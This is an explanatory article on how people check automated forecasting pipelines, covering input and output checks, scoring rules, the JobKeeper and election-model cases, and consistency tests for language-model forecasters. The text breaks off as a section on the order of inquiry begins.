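# Human oversight of automated forecasting: checking outputs, tracing faults and judging surprising results

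## What an automated forecasting pipeline does and where people intervene

An automated forecasting pipeline is a series of programs that collects and cleans data, runs a model on it and publishes a prediction, usually on a fixed schedule and with little or no human work on each prediction. Retailers use these pipelines to decide how much stock to order, grid operators to match electricity supply to demand, and health agencies to follow epidemics. The model may be a simple average, a statistical equation or a machine-learning system.

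A forecasting pipeline described as "automated" may be only partly automated. *Review of automated time series forecasting pipelines* (Meisenbacher, Turowski and colleagues, 2022) divides the design of a forecasting model into five parts: preparing the data, choosing which features of the data to use, setting the method's adjustable options, picking the method, and combining several forecasts into one. Most of the papers it covers automated only two or three of these parts. Once a pipeline is running, someone still has to decide whether the day's output can be released.

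Nagraj, Hulme-Lowe and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Infectious Disease Forecasting*, describe which steps they automated and which they left to people when forecasting Covid-19 and influenza for US states. Early each Monday, a scheduler starts a rented cloud computer, which fetches the week's data, fits the models, checks the format of the results, stores them and shuts down. The team then has the rest of the day to look at a plot for each state and remove any forecast that seems implausible before submitting the others. They advise other teams to automate producing forecasts but not submitting them, because even models that usually give reasonable results sometimes produce absurd curves. This advice is based on their own experience. They leave measuring the benefit of the review to future work and acknowledge that there is no settled definition of "plausible".

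### One forecast from raw data to release

Emergency hospital admissions are a useful example because real pipelines forecast them. NHS England's *FDP Product Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) describes one that produces daily forecasts of admissions through accident and emergency departments, one to three weeks ahead, for hospital sites, trusts (organisations that run hospitals), regions and the whole country. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT (2025), counted 170 active users a month across 50 organisations. Users may include bed managers, emergency consultants and regional planners, according to NHS England's *Accident and emergency admissions forecasting tool FDP product privacy notice*.

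In a smaller, invented example, a trust has three sites, A, B and C, which admit on average 100, 60 and 40 emergency patients a day, 200 in all. Every night its pipeline forecasts the next day's admissions.

The software first collects the data. It copies one row for each emergency admission of the past seven days from each site's records system, about 1,400 rows in all, and adds tomorrow's temperature forecast and any notices of planned closures at neighbouring hospitals. The cleaning stage takes these raw tables, deletes rows with duplicate record numbers, puts the dates into one format and counts the rows by site and day, which reduces the 1,400 rows to 21 counts. The real NHS pipeline narrows its data in much the same way, using only each patient's age and whether, when and where they were admitted.

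The model in the invented example takes the 21 counts and averages the seven for each site. It then raises each average by 5% for every degree below zero in the temperature forecast, and adds an allowance for patients who will come to the trust because of a closure elsewhere. On an ordinary day it outputs 100, 60 and 40. Post-processing adds these up to 200, attaches a range and formats the result for readers. The release step puts it on the bed managers' screens.

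Other pipelines build the total from individual patients. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*, built one in seven steps for a London teaching hospital:

1. Retrieve the records of everyone now in the emergency department.
2. Estimate each person's probability of admission.
3. Combine those into a probability for every possible number of admissions.
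4. Use recent waiting times to estimate each person's chance of admission within the next four or eight hours.
5. Combine those chances in turn.
6. Estimate how many people who have not yet arrived will also need a bed in that time.
7. Merge the two estimates into one distribution for the bed planners.

Because the pipeline is divided into steps, staff can compare the output of several steps with what then happened and so find the weak step.

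### Errors, probabilities and scores

A point forecast is a single number, such as 200 admissions tomorrow. A probability forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 16% chance of more than 210 admissions, or the chance of each possible number of admissions, as the pipeline of King and colleagues does.

The forecast error is the observed value minus the forecast, so 212 admissions against a forecast of 200 give an error of 12. The textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the observed value from the forecast, so its errors have the opposite sign, which matters when comparing two sets of errors. Another textbook section, *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, describes an error as the unpredictable part of an observation rather than a mistake. This is a little generous to models, since a bad one also produces errors, but even a perfect pipeline would have some.

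The standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. In the invented hospital example, it is 10 for the total. If the errors average zero and follow a bell curve, the actual number falls within 10 of the forecast on about two days in three, and within 20 on about nineteen days in twenty. The 16% above is the chance that the actual number exceeds a forecast of 200 by more than 10.

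Whether an error of a given size is good depends on how hard the thing is to forecast, so people need to compare the system with a baseline, which is a simple forecast such as last week's value. King and colleagues used a six-week rolling average, a rule of thumb common in hospitals. Over 97 days before the pandemic took hold, their forecasts for the eight hours after 16:00 missed by 4.0 admissions on average, and the rolling average missed by 6.5. With models that they trained on pandemic-era visits, the pipeline missed by 4.2 and the rolling average by 4.9. The pipeline's advantage had shrunk from 2.5 admissions to 0.7, although its own error had risen only slightly. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* puts the national tool at about twice the accuracy of a baseline model, but this is hard to weigh because it names neither the baseline nor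 the measure of accuracy.

A backtest estimates such errors before a system goes live. The forecaster goes back to a past date, gives the model only what people knew then, and compares the forecast with what followed. Forecasters repeat the test from a series of dates because, as Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin*, an outlier or a sudden shift near a single starting date can let a poor model beat a better one. A backtest also makes the model look more accurate than it is if there is leakage, which is information that would not have been available when the forecast was made.

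Probability forecasts need a different kind of check. One property to look for is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. In a worked example from Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition*, a forecaster gives 75% to twelve events and nine of them happen, which matches the forecast exactly. The same forecaster gives 0% to eight other events, but two of them happen, so that probability was too low. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency every day is well calibrated but can't tell a busy day from a quiet one.

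The Brier score measures both things at once. Its inventor, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was scoring rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In its present form, for *n* forecasts with probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose that on four days the invented hospital pipeline gives probabilities of 10%, 20%, 70% and 40% to "more than 210 admissions", and that the event happens on the last two days only. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. They add up to 0.50, and the score is 0.125. A forecaster who said 50% every day would have scored 0.25. (Brier's own formula also added the squares for the opposite event, so his scores for rain or no rain run from 0 to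 2 and are double today's.)

On the last of those invented days, the pipeline gave a 40% chance to an event that then happened. This doesn't show that the forecast was faulty, because events given 40% should happen four times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. To judge anything in between, people have to look at many forecasts together. A single miss doesn't show that a point forecast was faulty either. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, a miss of 15 or more happens about one day in seven even when nothing is wrong.

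### Four explanations of an odd forecast

Suppose the invented pipeline forecasts 300 admissions for tomorrow. If the usual 200 patients came, the error would be −100, or ten standard deviations. The forecast could still be right, because the standard deviation of 10 measures how far outcomes fall from forecasts, not how far forecasts fall from the usual level. A good forecast may be far from 200 when there is a reason.

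One explanation is bad input data. Site A has switched to a new records system, which sent the past week's admissions a second time under new record numbers. The cleaning stage deletes only records with repeated numbers, so the pipeline counts each of those admissions twice.

The code can also have a bug even when the data are right. For example, a programmer might rename site A in one file but not in another, causing post-processing to add the site's forecast to the total twice, once under each name. Bad data and bugs are both faults, which are places where the data or code differs from what the designers specified.

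In a misspecification, by contrast, everything works as designed, but the design describes the world badly. Suppose tomorrow's temperature forecast is −10 °C. The rule of 5% per degree, which came from mild winters, adds 50%, but severe cold really adds about 10%. Every model can be misspecified. OTexts' *The basic steps in a forecasting task* calls a model "an artificial construct" that rests on assumptions, and some of these will always be slightly wrong. A misspecification matters in practice when it shifts a forecast enough to change what people do.

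Lastly, the forecast of 300 may be correct. For example, a neighbouring hospital may have announced that it will close its emergency department tomorrow, so the 100 patients it would have admitted will go to sites A, B and C. In that case, the forecast has picked up a signal, meaning a real change in the world.

The table gives the invented figures for each case, always in the order A, B, C.

| Explanation | Seven-day averages | Site forecasts | Total forecast | Admissions to expect |
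|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input data | 200, 60, 40 | 200, 60, 40 | 300 | 200 |
| Bug | 100, 60, 40 | 100, 60, 40 | 300 | 200 |
| Misspecification | 100, 60, 40 | 150, 90, 60 | 300 | 220 |
| Signal | 100, 60, 40 | 160, 90, 50 | 300 | 300 |

A person who sees only the total cannot tell these cases apart, and neither can a simple automatic rule. Meisenbacher and colleagues note that anomalies in the data come from rare events as well as from errors, and they describe methods that replace any outlying value with the median of its neighbours. Such a rule would replace both a typing error and the peak of an epidemic.

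The explanations can also overlap. Morlidge (2018) writes in *Morlidge's Little Book of Operational Forecasting* that when a forecast has missed, the causes (a wrong model, a change in the thing being forecast, and noise) are "all jumbled up". The table omits noise because noise affects the outcome, and there is no outcome yet at this stage.

### What people can do about it

The most urgent decision is whether to release the forecast or hold it. Reviewers often have to decide before anyone knows the cause of a surprising result, because bed managers need a number in the morning. They can sometimes hold only part of a forecast, as Nagraj and colleagues could by dropping one state and submitting the rest. Reviewers can err in either direction, through automation bias (accepting an output because a system produced it) or algorithm aversion (rejecting an algorithm after seeing it err, even when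 it is more accurate than the alternative).

If the cause is a fault, staff fix it and run the pipeline again. In the invented example, they remove site A's duplicate records or correct the forgotten name in the code, and the forecast returns to 200.

An override changes one forecast by hand without changing the model. In the invented cold spell, a bed manager who remembers the last severe frost might replace 300 with 220 for tomorrow, but the model will run with the same rule the next night. The textbook chapter *Human judgment* finds that such changes are very common in practice and recommends them only when people have factual information that the model lacks.

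Changing the model means changing the rule itself, for instance by capping the effect of cold at 10%, which alters every later forecast for a very cold day. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, makes a similar distinction for banks whose models deteriorate. It lists overlays, which adjust a model's output, alongside adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment of the model.

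A repair and a model change may both involve a programmer editing a few lines, but only the model change alters the specification. The invented pipeline's designers always meant it to count each patient once and add each site once, so a repair restores what they had described and tested. Earlier backtests still apply, except for any days that the fault had spoiled. Capping the cold effect changes the specification, so the new model needs its own backtests.

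King and colleagues had to make a change of this kind. Their fourth step relied on past data about how long patients wait for admission, and those waits began to fluctuate after the Covid outbreak. Nothing had broken, but the team changed the step to use only the latest six weeks of data. In the version that went into service, the waiting-time curves update every night. These updates are not model changes, because the new specification requires them.

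All this assumes a written specification. Without one, two careful people can disagree about whether correcting a line of code is a repair. In the invented example of site A, a week of admissions appeared under new record numbers. If the specification is "count each patient once", the cleaning code has a bug, because it checks record numbers instead of patients. If the specification is "delete repeated record numbers", the code is correct and the error is in the data. Staff can then remove the duplicates tonight, but adding a check for repeated patients would change the specification.

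## Checking inputs and forecasts before release

Staff have to check a forecast before anyone knows the outcome, but they can compare the incoming data with what the pipeline should receive, the forecast's numbers with one another, and the whole forecast with earlier or simpler ones. The input checks come first because a fault in the data is easiest to see before the model averages it with the other inputs.

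Software can withhold impossible results, such as −5 admissions, without human review. Most faults, however, produce results that are merely unlikely or that look ordinary.

### Input checks

Several things can go wrong with the data that the invented hospital pipeline collects each night.

**Units.** Suppose the weather supplier in the invented example switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Tomorrow's −2 °C arrives as 28.4, which the model treats as Celsius. It therefore adds nothing for cold and forecasts 200 admissions instead of the 220 its rule gives for −2 °C. A check that accepts temperatures from −20 to 40 would miss the error, but a comparison with the previous night's value of −1 would show a jump of about 29 degrees.

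If a hypothetical site A sends its week of admissions twice, its daily counts double from 100 to 200 and the total number of rows received that night rises from 1,400 to 2,100. Range limits based on past data would stop both figures.

**Missing records.** In an invented example, site C stops sending data at midday and delivers 20 rows for the day instead of 40. Its seven-day average falls only from 40 to 37, and the trust's forecast falls from 200 to 197, which nobody would question. The shortfall is obvious only in the daily count, so the check has to run on the 21 daily counts, not the averages. The software should also store a missing count as missing rather than as zero, because a zero could mean a day without patients.

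**Stale records.** A file can arrive on time but contain last week's data. Range checks don't catch this, because one week's admissions look much like another's. Staff need to check the newest date in each file and whether all its counts match those in an earlier file.

To catch a duplicate copy like the one in the invented site A example, the software has to search for records with the same patient and arrival time, as well as for repeated record numbers.

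### JobKeeper: an input error that matched the forecast

In the Fahrenheit example, the fault produced the most ordinary forecast possible. Something similar happened in Australia in 2020, on a much larger scale.

JobKeeper was a wage subsidy that paid employers $1,500 a fortnight for each eligible employee. When the government designed it in March 2020, the Australian Treasury expected it to cover about 6.5 million people. Employers then reported their number of eligible employees on an enrolment form. According to the Treasury's *JobKeeper update* (2020), 910,055 businesses had enrolled by 20 May, and the numbers on their forms also added up to around 6.5 million. That week, the Treasury published a new estimate of 3.5 million.

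About 1,000 businesses had made large errors on the form. Most often, they entered the money they expected instead of the number of employees, and over 500 businesses with one eligible employee entered 1,500. Each of these overstated its staff by 1,499, so 500 of them added about 750,000 to the count. If the other 500 or so businesses account for the rest of the three million gap, they overstated their staff by about 4,500 each, roughly the result of an employer with three employees making the same mistake. The forms with large errors, one in 900, may therefore have produced nearly half of the total.

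The tax office had some input checks. According to The New Daily's *Cormann blames JobKeeper bungle on economic uncertainty*, its commissioner told a Senate committee that staff had rejected many forms on which employers had entered telephone numbers, bank details or business numbers. Those numbers were too large to be employee counts. But some employers do have 1,500 employees, so a range check could not reject that figure without also rejecting correct forms.

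Other checks could have found the error. One is to count how often each value occurs, since hundreds of employers are unlikely to have exactly 1,500 employees, which was also the amount of the fortnightly payment. Another is to compare the forms with a separate record of employee numbers. By 20 May, the tax office had processed claims from 759,654 businesses for about 2.9 million employees, an average of 3.8 each, while the forms implied 7.1. At 3.8 each, all 910,055 enrolled businesses would have about 3.5 million employees, which matches the Treasury's new estimate.

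The tax office and the Australian Treasury found the error by this kind of comparison, when they reconciled payments with the forms. They had not checked earlier because the numbers on the forms did not affect payments, which depended on a later declaration for each employee. Staff had focused on paying the right people quickly. This was reasonable, and the Treasury reported that the error had not affected any payment.

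The form error did not cause the forecast error, because the Treasury had made its forecast before any employer filled in a form. Correcting every form would have left that forecast about three million too high. The Treasury secretary explained, according to The New Daily, that officials had costed the scheme for a lockdown like Italy's or China's, with a 25% fall in GDP in the June quarter. By June they expected a fall of about 8.5%. An analysis in The Guardian (2020) accepts this as part of the explanation but notes that Australia was already a week into its lockdown when the government announced the scheme. It adds that some eligible businesses may never have applied, and that several assumptions may have been too high at once. The revised estimate was close to the average of 3.6 million people paid each month in the scheme's first six months, a figure given in the Australian National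 Audit Office's *Administration of the JobKeeper Scheme* (2022).

The two errors were separate, but the error in the forms hid the one in the forecast. On 12 May, the treasurer told parliament that the scheme was on track, with 5.5 million employees assessed as eligible. Correct forms would have contradicted the forecast and given officials a reason to review it. Instead, the faulty total seemed to confirm the forecast independently. If staff investigate only when a number surprises them, they will miss errors that match their expectations. The remedy is to run the same checks every time, even when the result looks right.

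### Output checks

After the model runs, the software can test the forecast's arithmetic. Patient counts can't be negative, and the parts must sum to the total. In the four invented cases with a forecast of 300, the sum check finds only the bug, where the sites add up to 200. In the other three cases the sites add up to 300, so the check passes a forecast built on duplicate records as well as a correct one.

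Forecasts that give a range usually consist of quantiles. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. For example, a hypothetical forecast of 200 with a standard deviation of 10 has 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of about 187, 200 and 213. The quantiles must rise in that order.

However, quantiles for the parts should not normally sum to the quantile for the total, because the sites rarely all have a very busy day together. Suppose the errors at the three invented sites are independent, with standard deviations of 7.1, 5.5 and 4.5. The total then has a standard deviation of 10 and a correct 90% quantile of 213, but the three sites' 90% quantiles add up to about 222. Checking that these quantiles sum to the total's would flag a good forecast every night.

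Probabilities for a full set of exclusive outcomes must add up to one. If the probabilities from a pipeline like King and colleagues' added up to 0.97, for example, the code might have left out the busiest days.

A forecast can pass all these tests and still be ten times too high, so staff also compare it with the previous run and with a baseline. Comparing runs works best when both forecast the same day, as happens with successive runs of a tool that looks three weeks ahead. For example, if the forecast for the 14th rises from 200 to 260 overnight, new data should explain the change. This comparison misses slow drift, because a fault that adds 2% a day would pass every night yet leave the forecast about 50% too high after three weeks. A baseline that does not share the fault would reveal the error.

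A simple baseline can be accurate enough to check a forecast against. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) tested a system that decides for each question which of several forecasting methods to trust. Its mean Brier score over 16 sets of questions was 0.1839. A much simpler method, which relies mainly on how often a series has risen over similar periods in the past, scored 0.1841. A forecast that differs greatly from such a baseline needs an explanation, which may be a real signal.

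### What the COVID-19 Forecast Hub screened

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had to apply such checks to other people's forecasts. From April 2020, it collected weekly forecasts of deaths, and later cases, from teams in universities, government and industry. It combined them into a single forecast, called an ensemble, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in official communications.

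Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the entry rules. For each place, a team had to supply every quantile (seven for cases, 23 for deaths) for each of the next four weeks. The Hub also required non-negative predictions of cases and deaths, with quantiles in the right order. A team could leave out some states without losing its place in the ensemble for the others.

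A forecast can satisfy these rules and still be too high or too low. Ray and colleagues report that teams occasionally submitted outlying forecasts because of software errors, incorrect model assumptions or models that reacted badly to anomalies in the data. In February 2021, for instance, Ohio's data showed a large spike in reported deaths, and that week different teams' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. The next week's version of the data spread those deaths over earlier dates.

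The Hub at first took the mean of the submitted forecasts. In July 2020, it switched to the median, which *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes as the middle value across all models at each quantile level. If five teams forecast 190, 200, 205, 210 and 2,000 deaths, the mean is 561, far from what any team expects. The median is 205, and would still be 205 if the last team had forecast 20,000. The European hub made the same change a year later, according to *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*.

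With a median, the Hub could publish on time without first deciding which submissions were faulty. But a median gives a team that is alone in correctly forecasting a surge no more influence than a lone team with a bug. It also gives no protection when most models react to the same bad data. Ray and colleagues conclude that an equally weighted median is a good choice when some submissions don't fit the data and the ranking of teams keeps changing. They find that giving more weight to the better teams can help when those teams have a stable record. The Hub began doing this for forecasts of deaths in November 2021.

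### The cost of a threshold

The right threshold for flagging unlikely values depends on how many series the pipeline handles. Suppose a retailer forecasts sales of 10,000 products a day and flags any product whose latest sales differ from the forecast by more than three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each product has a 0.27% chance of exceeding that limit. The retailer will then get an average of 27 flags a day even when nothing is wrong, and reviewing them at ten minutes each will take four and a half hours.

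Real errors often have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so extreme values are more common. The table compares the normal distribution with a common heavy-tailed alternative, the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom. The last column gives the chance, assuming normal errors, of flagging a product when a fault has raised its sales figure by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False flags a day, normal errors | False flags a day, heavy-tailed errors | Chance of flagging the fault |
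|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 455 | 474 | 31% |
| 3 | 27 | 132 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 48 | 0.6% |

Raising the threshold from two to three saves a lot of work, but the retailer then misses 93% of faults of this size. With heavy tails, it also gets five times as many false flags as the usual calculation predicts. The figure of 27 is an average, and the flags will not arrive evenly. A heatwave or a public holiday can push hundreds of products over the limit on the same day.

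The share of flags that point to real faults also matters. If ten products a day have faults large enough to exceed any of these thresholds, a threshold of three gives the retailer about 37 flags a day, ten of them real. A threshold of two gives about 465 with the same ten real faults, and analysts who find nothing wrong in 98% of flags will probably stop looking carefully.

*Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2018), which introduced Facebook's forecasting software Prophet, proposed an "analyst-in-the-loop" process for directing analysts' attention when there are too many forecasts to inspect. The software fits a model to each time series, backtests it from several past dates, and sends the problem cases to an analyst, who looks at the forecast and adjusts the model.

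The analyst can use the pattern of the errors to decide where to start. If a model does much worse than the baselines, it may be misspecified, for example in its trend or seasonal pattern. If every method has a large error on the same date, that date is probably an outlier. If the errors grow sharply from one starting date to the next, the process behind the data may have changed. This approach flags series with a poor record, but faults can also appear in series that have always been forecast well, so the checks on inputs and outputs have to run on all 10,000.

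### Behind the headline number

A pipeline may publish one prominent number that depends on thousands of others. An election model's headline figure, for example, is each candidate's chance of winning, which the model calculates by simulating the results in every US state many times. In 2020, the statistician Andrew Gelman examined these simulations for two rival models, one from the website FiveThirtyEight and one he had helped build for *The Economist*.

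In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast*, Gelman (2020) examined 40,000 simulations that FiveThirtyEight had put online. The chances for individual states looked mostly reasonable, so he checked how the results in different states were related. He found that Donald Trump was sometimes less likely to win one state in simulations where he won another. Trump won New Jersey, a safe Democratic state, in about 1% of simulations, and in those his chance of winning Alaska was 58%, compared with 80% in the rest. His chance of winning Mississippi was 31% in the simulations where he won Washington state and 90% in those where he lost it.

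Simulation noise does not explain this. One per cent of 40,000 is about 400 simulations, enough to estimate a figure of 58% to within about five percentage points.

Gelman had earlier conjectured that FiveThirtyEight was adding a separate error to each state, drawn from a distribution with wide tails. Such an error could give Trump a simulated win in New Jersey without affecting other states. After looking at the simulations, Gelman concluded that this was only part of the explanation. Many correlations between states were also low throughout, and the one between Washington and Mississippi was −0.42.

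Low correlations have a further effect, because errors in different states then cancel out in the national result. For *n* equally large states with the same standard deviation *σ* and the same correlation *ρ* between each pair, the national standard deviation is

*σ* × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*]

If a modeller wants a national standard deviation of 2 percentage points across 50 states of equal size, each state needs a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the correlation between states is 0.8, and 4.3 points when it is 0.2. The national forecast looks the same in both cases, but the model with the lower correlation gives upsets in safe states a much higher probability. Gelman thinks this may be why FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden a 2% or 3% chance of winning Alabama.

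Nate Silver, who ran FiveThirtyEight, replied that the correlations came from detailed data and that such criticisms were "more debatable than wrong". One reader of Gelman's post also defended the model, arguing that a very large upset in one state may have a cause peculiar to that state. Gelman answered that the main sources of uncertainty, polling errors and late changes of opinion, tend to affect the whole country. His argument seems stronger for Alaska and New Jersey, because a local cause in New Jersey would explain an unchanged chance in Alaska but not a lower one. Gelman could not tell whether the correlations came from a bug or a modelling choice, and he acknowledged that he might have made a mistake himself.

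*The Economist*'s model had the opposite problem. A reader noticed that Biden won Ohio in 13,789 of its 40,000 simulations, and won the presidency in all 13,789. In *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman agreed that a chance of less than 1 in 40,000 seemed too low for Biden winning Ohio but losing the presidency. They suggested that anyone who wanted wider tails should put them in an error shared by the whole country rather than in separate errors for each state.

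The modellers then ran their model on the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. Gelman's *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* (2020) reports that nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside the 95% intervals, when 5% should have. Three were so extreme that, with a calibrated model, even one such result would occur only about once in 6,000 forecasts. Gelman writes that the team had missed this because "we weren't looking at those tails". They had been checking the national result and the swing states.

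The team decided not to fix the problem before the vote because they expected it to have no real effect on the national forecast. That was reasonable when Biden's chance was about 85%, but the argument weakened as his chance rose. When Gelman's *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (2020) appeared, the model gave Biden more than a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, and a tie was about three standard deviations from its central forecast. The chance of a result beyond that point is about 1 in 740 under a normal distribution, and 1 in 50 under a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom on the same scale. Gelman cautioned that changing the error terms inside the model would move the final forecast by less than this. By then he thought the team should have used the wider tails from the start, and he left open whether to add them before the election.

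The same post describes a test of whether a model responds properly to its inputs. The team raised Biden's share by four points in every Pennsylvania poll and ran the model again. Its estimate for the state rose by about three points. The team wanted the estimate to rise by less than the polls did, because all the polls in a state can be wrong in the same direction. If the estimate had not moved, it would have shown that the model was not using the state's polls.

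Publishing the details led outsiders to check the work. A reader of *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* found that the code divided by 1.68 where it should have used 1.64, and the team confirmed the mistake. The same reader calculated that events to which the model gave a 1% chance had happened 6% to 10% of the time, which meant much worse calibration than the team's own figures showed. Correcting a related error reduced the disagreement between the two sets of results but did not eliminate it.

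### Consistency tests for language-model forecasters

Forecasters built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually answer each question separately, so their answers can contradict each other. For example, such a system may give a candidate a higher probability of winning by at least 5% than of winning by at least 1%. At least one of those probabilities must be wrong, and a reviewer can tell this before the election.

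Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of probability into automatic tests. Four of them are:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1.
- **Paraphrase:** two wordings of the same question get the same probability.
- **Consequence:** if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
- **Conditional:** P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

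To measure a violation, they treat the probabilities as betting prices and calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee whatever happens. For negation, with probability *p* for the event and *q* for its opposite, this is

−2 log[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)]

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.6, the result is about 0.01, which is the threshold for failure. The tests need a threshold because a language model seldom gives exactly the same answer twice. On questions from prediction websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation tests, 56% of the paraphrase tests and 27% of the consequence tests.

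More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On the same questions, the correlation between violations of the conditional rule and the Brier score was 0.92. The link was much less reliable for other rules. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on these questions but −0.36 on a second set that the researchers generated from news articles. They tested only a few forecasters and acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

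A forecaster can pass the consistency tests without being accurate. For example, one that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase tests perfectly. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove violations. It became more consistent on the rules they targeted, but its accuracy and its consistency on other rules did not reliably improve.

Inconsistency can be worse when several models share the work. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market launch by an AI start-up in 2026 would come from a particular sector. Each model was given a different sector and no information about the other models. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. Across 1,876 groups of related questions,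 between 33% and 94% of the combined answers broke a consistency rule, depending on the type of rule and counting even small violations. Asking another language model to combine the answers did not solve the problem.

The simplest repair is for the software to move the probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules, which in this example means subtracting about 0.375 from each. Kotawala shows that this improves the expected Brier score if the true probabilities obey the same rules. But the improvement may be small, because the calculation cannot identify which of the original answers was bad.

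In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the investment firm Bridgewater, tried to supply that missing information. For each question, they generated related ones, such as its opposite and a series of broader and narrower versions, and had a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer them all. They then trained a smaller model to read all the answers and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the probabilities. They compared this method with simpler corrections on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026.

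| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the "adds up to one" rules | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Negative numbers are improvements. The two methods that removed every violation were not the most accurate, and the untrained language model produced perfectly consistent forecasts that were worse than the originals. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from their trained model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from seeing that reasoning.

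Training a model for accuracy alone may also reduce the problem. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a model trained on the outcomes of past forecasts produced fewer violations, although the training had not targeted them.

All these tests depend on knowing how the questions are related. Yuan and colleagues generated the related questions themselves, so they knew which rules applied. In a pipeline that publishes hundreds of separately worded forecasts, someone first has to identify which ones constrain one another, or the tests will miss contradictions between them.

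## Deciding whether a surprising forecast is an error or a real signal

Checks on inputs and outputs can show that a forecast is unusual, but they often can't show why. Someone then has to estimate how likely a fault is and decide what to publish before knowing whether there is one.

### Twyman's law

Market researchers have a rule of thumb for striking results, which they call Twyman's law after the British audience researcher Tony Twyman. It holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Whether this is true of a particular pipeline depends on how often faults occur, how often a fault produces a striking forecast, and how often a sound pipeline produces one. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, combines the three:

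P(fault, given a striking forecast) = *fa* / [*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*]

Here *f* is the share of days with a fault, *a* is the chance of a striking forecast on a day with a fault, and *b* is the chance of one on a day without.

Suppose that in the invented hospital pipeline, faults occur on 2% of days. A fault produces a forecast like 300 with probability 0.2, and a sound pipeline produces one with probability 0.001. In 10,000 days there are 200 with a fault, and 40 of those give a forecast like 300. The other 9,800 days give about 10. A fault is therefore behind 40 of the 50 striking forecasts, or 80%. (This treats every sound forecast of 300 as a real surge. A misspecification, such as the exaggerated rule for cold weather, would be a third possibility with its own probability.)

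Twyman's law holds whenever *fa* is larger than (1 − *f*)*b*. In the invented example, a fault is 200 times as likely as a sound pipeline to produce a forecast like 300, so the law holds if faults occur on more than about one day in 200. If they occurred only once a year, the chance that a fault produced the forecast would be 35%, so the law would fail. The law also fails when there is a known reason to expect a striking figure. If a neighbouring hospital has announced a closure, and a sound pipeline then forecasts about 300 half the time, the chance that a fault produced the forecast is below 1%.

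Staff can estimate *f* and *a* from a log of past faults, and *b* from backtests. All three estimates will be rough because the events are rare. If *b* in the invented example were 0.003 instead of 0.001, the chance of a fault would fall from 80% to 58%.

In the invented example, the forecast is not close to 300 on 160 of the 200 days with a fault. Twyman's law doesn't help reviewers catch those forecasts that look ordinary, as the JobKeeper count did.

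### How much a second model adds

The obvious next step is to check whether another model gives a similar forecast. Suppose the invented trust has a second model that uses different data. The probability that it also forecasts about 300 is 0.8 if the surge is real, but only 0.05 if the first pipeline has a fault. If it does forecast about 300, the chance of a fault falls from 80% to 20%.

If the second model uses the same data feed, duplicate records will raise both forecasts. If it then agrees with the first model with probability 0.7 when there is a fault, its agreement barely changes the probability of a fault, as the table of invented figures shows.

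| Evidence in 10,000 days | Days with a fault | Days with a real surge | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pipeline forecasts about 300 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Independent model agrees | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Independent model disagrees | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| Model on the same feed agrees | 28 | 8 | 78% |
| Model on the same feed disagrees | 12 | 2 | 86% |

Two models can be independent for one kind of fault but not another. A model that a different team wrote for the same feed is a good check on bugs in the first team's code, but it is almost useless for catching bad data in the feed. In the invented example, phoning site A would be a better check on the data than adding a third model.

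### The order of inquiry

Reviewers can save time by asking four questions in order.

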